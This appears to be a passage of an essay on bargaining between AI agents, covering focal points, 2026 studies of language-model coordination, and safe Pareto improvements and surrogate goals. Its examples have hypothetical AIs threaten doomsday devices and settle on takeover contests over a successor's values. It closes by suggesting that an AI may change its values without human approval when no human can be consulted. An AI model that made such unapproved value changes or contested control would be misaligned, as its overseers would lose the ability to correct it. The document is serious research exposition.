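Alice might also predict Bob's choice by asking which option stands out. Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever seems most obvious. If two people win a prize only when they name the same number from 1 to 100, many say 1, 50 or 100. Such choices are called focal points.

An even split is an excellent candidate for a focal point in the division of 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, explain mathematically when focal points work. If two players differ in how they rank the equilibria by how much they stand out, they may not share a focal point. But they may still converge if only one equilibrium stays the same when the players swap places. Swapping Alice and Bob turns 70/30 into 30/70 but leaves 50/50 unchanged, so agents can single out 50/50 even if they find different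 things striking.

This works less well when the situation is lopsided. In the earlier example where Bob has no use for more than 50 units, the Nash solution gives each agent 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 67 and Bob 33. Suppose half of all agents find the Nash solution obvious, the other half find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution obvious, and each assumes the other agent sees things the same way. In half of the pairings, the agents choose the same solution and divide all the units. In a quarter, Alice demands 67 and Bob demands 50, and they fight. In the remaining quarter, Alice demands 50 and Bob demands 33, which leaves 17 units unclaimed.

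DiGiovanni thinks rational agents would form several clusters, since they may reason in different ways, and that only agents in the same cluster could predict each other accurately from similarity alone. An agent that knew about the clusters could at least be wary of trusting its intuitions about a stranger, but it would still have to decide what to demand.

### What language models do

Two studies from 2026 test how well language models coordinate and how closely they follow equilibrium. Neither lets the models make commitments or inspect each other's programs, and the only penalty for a mistake is losing points described in a prompt. The main results come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the strongest systems now available. The studies therefore provide little evidence about high-stakes bargaining between future AIs, though they show how a prediction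 based on similarity could go wrong.

Aharon and colleagues gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, a player scores only if a partner picks the same option. Aharon's team ran each question 90 times and measured how often two randomly chosen players would match. On their scale, random choice would give about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options would give 5.

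| Asked to coordinate | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models (70 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models (72 billion parameters) | 1.92 | 2.14 |

These scores are for models of the same family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people did clearly better than the pooled models on the Nottingham questions. A group mixing people with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did worse still, scoring 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. This is roughly what one would expect from DiGiovanni's clusters.

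The individual answers show why. Given a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. When people had to guess which of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, they mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the order. A prompt telling the models to consider what people from the city would choose raised their scores, so some of the gap came from the models not thinking about who their partner was.

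The same researchers tested a game closer to bargaining. Two players sit at different places on a board with discs of various values, and each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Two people earned 51.5 between them on average, and a language model paired with human players' recorded choices earned about 61. A program that claimed every disc for itself brought the joint total down to about 26 when it took the first seat, and two such programs lost 41.6 between them. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff hardly changed its results. These results are mildly encouraging, but each disc's distance from the players gave them an obvious way to divide the board, and the penalty for disagreeing was small.

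Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play 50-round games against copies of themselves and against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated every time with their copies. Only the smallest, Llama-3-8B, played close to the equilibrium, by almost always defecting. When the researchers relabelled "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square" but kept the payoffs the same, the larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time, so much of their earlier cooperation had depended on the words.

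Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the smallest model's internal state. It favoured defection through about the first three quarters of the layers, then swung strongly towards cooperation, and the final layer partly reversed that swing. They could move the model from certain defection to cooperation with a probability of over 90% by adjusting one component of that state. The late swing disappeared with the neutral labels.

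They then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17%, Llama-3-8B's in 8% and Llama-3-70B's in none. Knowing that another agent was generally capable would have been a poor basis for predicting that it would play an equilibrium in these games.

Their most relevant game for Alice and Bob is Battle of the Sexes, in which player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. Without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings of different models settled mostly or entirely on the opera, even though B knew that football gave it a higher payoff. When the models reasoned step by step, B began to press for football. In games between copies of the same model, three of the four models coordinated less well with reasoning, while Qwen2.5-32B coordinated better. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that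 the opera was also listed first, so they can't tell whether the models were deferring to player A or just choosing the first option. If the models were just choosing the first option, two models that each had their own preferred option listed first might well have clashed.

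## Whether incompatible demands have to end in costly conflict

Even if Alice and Bob fail to predict each other and lock in incompatible demands, they could still limit the damage. A war, a lawsuit and a coin toss can all settle the same dispute, but they do very different amounts of harm. Some researchers therefore try to make clashes less harmful instead of preventing them.

Their main tool is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an SPI as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off. It is "safe" because this holds whatever their original strategies were.

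Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022, for people who have delegates play a game for them and can't say how likely the delegates are to play it one way or another. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory. They could tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each party the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war. With Fearon's numbers, the lottery is worth $50 to each party and the war only $30.

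An ordinary deal is harder to reach because each side compares it with what it expects to get without one. If Alice and Bob each expect to get 70, neither wants an even split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side may also pretend to expect its favourite outcome. Replacing a war with a lottery avoids this problem, as long as neither side changes its demands in response.

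### A renegotiation program, line by line

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs, Alice and Bob, negotiate over the values of a successor AI by submitting programs to a central server at the same time. Alice's program demands a 50% share no matter what. Bob's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if she refuses. If they submit these programs, the device goes off.

Each could instead submit a renegotiation program, which contains the original program and adds a procedure for clashes. Following the algorithm in DiGiovanni and colleagues, Alice's would work like this:

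1. Check whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run Alice's original program, which demands 50%.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two original programs met. Here, they demand 50% and 80%, and the device goes off.
3. Compare the replacements that the two sides propose for this outcome. Both propose that each AI attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
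4. If the proposals match, carry out Alice's part of the replacement.
5. If they don't match, carry out her part of the original outcome.

Alice and Bob still disagree about the successor's values, and a contest for control could be very harmful, but both prefer such a contest to the device.

### Why the program can keep its demand

A program that lowers its demand to avoid a clash gives the other side a reason to ask for more. Alice's renegotiation program never accepts 20 in place of the 50 she demanded. If Bob insists on 80, he gets a contest instead, so he can't treat her willingness to renegotiate as a sign that she'll give way.

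Bob might still demand more because a clash has become less harmful. The algorithm partly prevents this, because in step 2 each original program responds only to the other original program. Bob's original program therefore can't demand 50 if Alice won't renegotiate and 80 if she will. He could submit another kind of program that makes this distinction, but Alice's program wouldn't recognise it as a renegotiation program in step 1 and so would offer no fallback.

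The Center on Long-Term Risk states the argument more generally. Suppose Alice offers the fallback only to a Bob who doesn't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. If he bargains harder because of the fallback, he loses it, so the fallback gives him no reason to bargain harder. A Bob who would have demanded 80 anyway still qualifies, so the demands can still clash.

### What the 2024 result guarantees

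DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each agent would choose renegotiation for its own benefit. They assume that each agent chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. They don't assume a Nash equilibrium.

The first result is that an agent does at least as well by adding renegotiation to whatever program it would otherwise have used, provided the agent is certain nobody will punish it for this. If Bob won't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, Alice gets what she would have got anyway. If he proposes the same replacement, she does at least as well and may do better.

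But the two proposals have to match. If Alice proposes a contest and Bob proposes a coin toss, the device goes off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it looks a lot like the original bargaining problem.

To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a rule that both agents accept in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents must agree on one rule, but they should have little reason to disagree about which, because each can adjust its set to compensate for a rule that favours the other.

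The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, an agent never loses by adding a particular group of outcomes to its set. These outcomes leave the agent no worse off and give the other agent no more than it would have got anyway or its fallback payoff, whichever is higher. An agent's fallback payoff is the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. If both agents add these outcomes, their sets overlap and each gets at least its fallback payoff.

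In the paper's example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, are scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice's owner and 1 to Bob's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the AIs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each AI submits a program that always demands its owner's favourite slot, because it thinks the other will probably yield, so the owners don't meet. The first two slots are efficient, and each owner gets 1 from the one they like less. With the added outcomes, the AIs can settle on the third slot, which gives each owner as much as they would have got if their AI had given in completely.

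The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the theorem as guaranteeing that no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. If Alice demands 50 out of 100 and Bob demands 80, full concession would leave Alice with 20 and Bob with 50. However, the paper defines the fallback by which efficient outcomes are possible, not by what the agents demand. If they can divide the 100 in any way, one efficient division gives Alice nothing and another gives Bob nothing, so the theorem guarantees each only 0. It guarantees 20 and 50 only if every efficient deal lies between their demands.

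| Efficient divisions available | Guaranteed to Alice | Guaranteed to Bob | Units that may go to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any division of 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alice gets 20 to 50, Bob gets the rest | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 30/70, 50/50 and 70/30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

So if any division is possible and conflict is worth 0 to both sides, the guarantee adds nothing. It helps much more when conflict is worse than surrender. Suppose the doomsday device would leave Alice and Bob at −100 each, a combined 300 units below an efficient deal. The guarantee raises each of them to 0, which recovers 200 of those units. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* emphasises this kind of case, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, and so they avoid annihilation.

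Giving each side whatever the other's demand leaves for it would guarantee Alice 20 and Bob 50, even when any division is possible, but it has the same weakness as Armstrong's version of stepping down. Bob would get 50 even if his demand clashed with Alice's, so he would risk nothing by demanding 80, whereas a fallback of 0 still gives him a reason to moderate his demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their assumptions don't guarantee the agents noticeably more than the fallback payoffs, even if the agents renegotiate over many rounds and both gain in every round. Each may expect the other to offer nearly everything by the last round, so both make only tiny offers and end up barely above the fallback.

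### Higher demands because conflict costs less

An SPI leaves everyone better off if the original demands stay the same. But an agent that expects a less harmful fallback may demand more to begin with, as Clippy feared Friendly would.

Suppose Bob chooses between demanding 50, which Alice would accept, and demanding 80. He thinks that if he demands 80, she will give way with probability *q* and otherwise insist on 50. Doomsday is worth −100 to each of them, and a contest without the device is worth 20. If a clash leads to doomsday, demanding 80 is better for Bob only when *q* is above 5/6. If it leads to the contest, *q* only has to be above 1/2.

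Alice therefore wants assurance that joining won't raise Bob's demand. One possible condition is *participation independence*, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI. DiGiovanni's remedy for the dispute between Friendly and Clippy was a promise of this kind. If Bob satisfies the condition, Alice can't lower his demand by refusing to join. Agents automatically satisfy the condition when they choose renegotiation programs simultaneously, because neither can adjust its choice to the other's, and the original programs ignore the renegotiation procedure.

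This may not be enough. Suppose Bob puts *q* at 0.6 and expects Alice to join the SPI. Demanding 80 is worth 56 to him on average, so he submits a program that demands 80 from everyone. If he had known she wouldn't join, demanding 80 would have been worth only 8, and he would have demanded 50. His program satisfies participation independence, since it demands 80 whether or not she joins. If Alice insists on 50, she gets 20 by joining and −100 by staying out, so she should join. But she would have got 50 if the SPI had never been available.

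The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a stricter condition for such cases, *foreknowledge independence*. It requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. Bob would then have to demand 50. The Center says in its agenda that the precise argument for requiring this is less clear, though some researchers consider the condition important. One advantage is that an AI meeting the condition doesn't become more aggressive towards agents that never adopt SPIs.

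Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the incentive to demand more by improving every outcome in proportion. Their players play a symbolic game, for example by writing a move on paper, and commit to let its result determine what they do in the real game. In their version of Chicken, the payoffs change as follows, with the daring player's payoff listed first when the players choose different moves.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
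|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both versions, a player should dare only if it thinks the other will swerve with probability above 5/6, so the milder crash gives neither player a new reason to dare. The extra value comes from an added move, "Concede", that gives one player 8 and the other 0. Neither player would choose it unilaterally, but they can agree to use it and share the gain.

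This method can't help in the plain division of 100. The even split and the two unequal splits already use the full 100, so the new game can't raise one agent's payoff without lowering the other's. A proportional change that keeps the payoffs of 30, 50 and 70 unchanged must also keep the conflict payoff at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a more ambitious scheme, in which the players sell an outside party a financial claim that depends on the result. They show that this makes an SPI possible in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary, which includes the division of 100. But Alice and Bob would need a willing buyer before they bargained.

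### Where the assumptions could fail

The 2024 theorem assumes that agents commit simultaneously and independently. If Alice publicly commits to a fallback first, Bob can take it into account when he sets his demand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops this assumption. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but has not yet checked this carefully. The theorem also excludes agents that treat their own commitments as significant evidence about the other side's, so it doesn't cover copies that reason this way.

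A more serious problem is the assumption that nobody will punish an agent for adding fallback outcomes to its set. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* originally called its assumptions about beliefs "mild", but since July 2026 it has called them "arguably strong". In a comment headed *Update for readers*, one of its authors accepts an objection from Lukas Finnveden and calls the original argument "pretty questionable".

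In the scheduling example, Alice's offer to always accept the third slot as a fallback may make Bob less willing to compromise. Suppose he could agree to a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 to each owner, or hold out for his favourite, worth 3 to his owner. If failure would mean no meeting, holding out is worth the risk only when he thinks its chance of success is above 2/3. With Alice's fallback, that threshold drops to 1/2.

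Under the proposed repair, Alice adds the fallback only if Bob doesn't respond by narrowing his own set, so he can't gain by narrowing it. The author thinks this is promising but isn't very confident that it works. The Center's agenda, however, says the repair looks straightforward, though nobody has yet confirmed it formally.

Conditional offers also do little about agents that stay out of the scheme. Such an agent might demand more from every SPI user because it fears that others could exploit it if it responded to finer details. Threatening to withhold the fallback doesn't deter this agent, since it never wanted the fallback.

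Suppose half of Alice's possible counterparts use SPIs and half don't, and that 10% of each group would demand 80. With the payoffs above, joining the SPI users gains her 6 units on average, because it replaces doomsday with a contest when she clashes with one of them. But she loses 150 units from each extra clash with an outsider. So joining leaves her worse off if it raises the share of outsiders who demand 80 from 10% to more than 18%, even though the SPI works perfectly among those who use it.

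Participation independence also brings back Clippy's problem of verifying what the other side would otherwise have demanded. If Bob's program is short, though, Alice can run it with a different input. The symbolic games avoid much of this problem, since the players mainly have to check that everyone carries out the actions the result calls for. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study these games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, alongside settings where players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default.

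Another option is a *surrogate goal*. Alice builds a successor that also cares about something unimportant to her, and that gives in to threats against that thing as readily as to threats against what she really values. If threatening the surrogate is slightly easier for Bob, he has reason to do that instead, and if he carries out the threat, her original goal is unharmed. He might be able to verify the change to her successor's goals without reconstructing what she would otherwise have done. But if Alice fixes her demands first and adopts the surrogate goal later, Bob may suspect that she chose high demands because she expected the threats would no longer hurt her.

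The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use SPIs by default but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, partly because an early commitment could accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.
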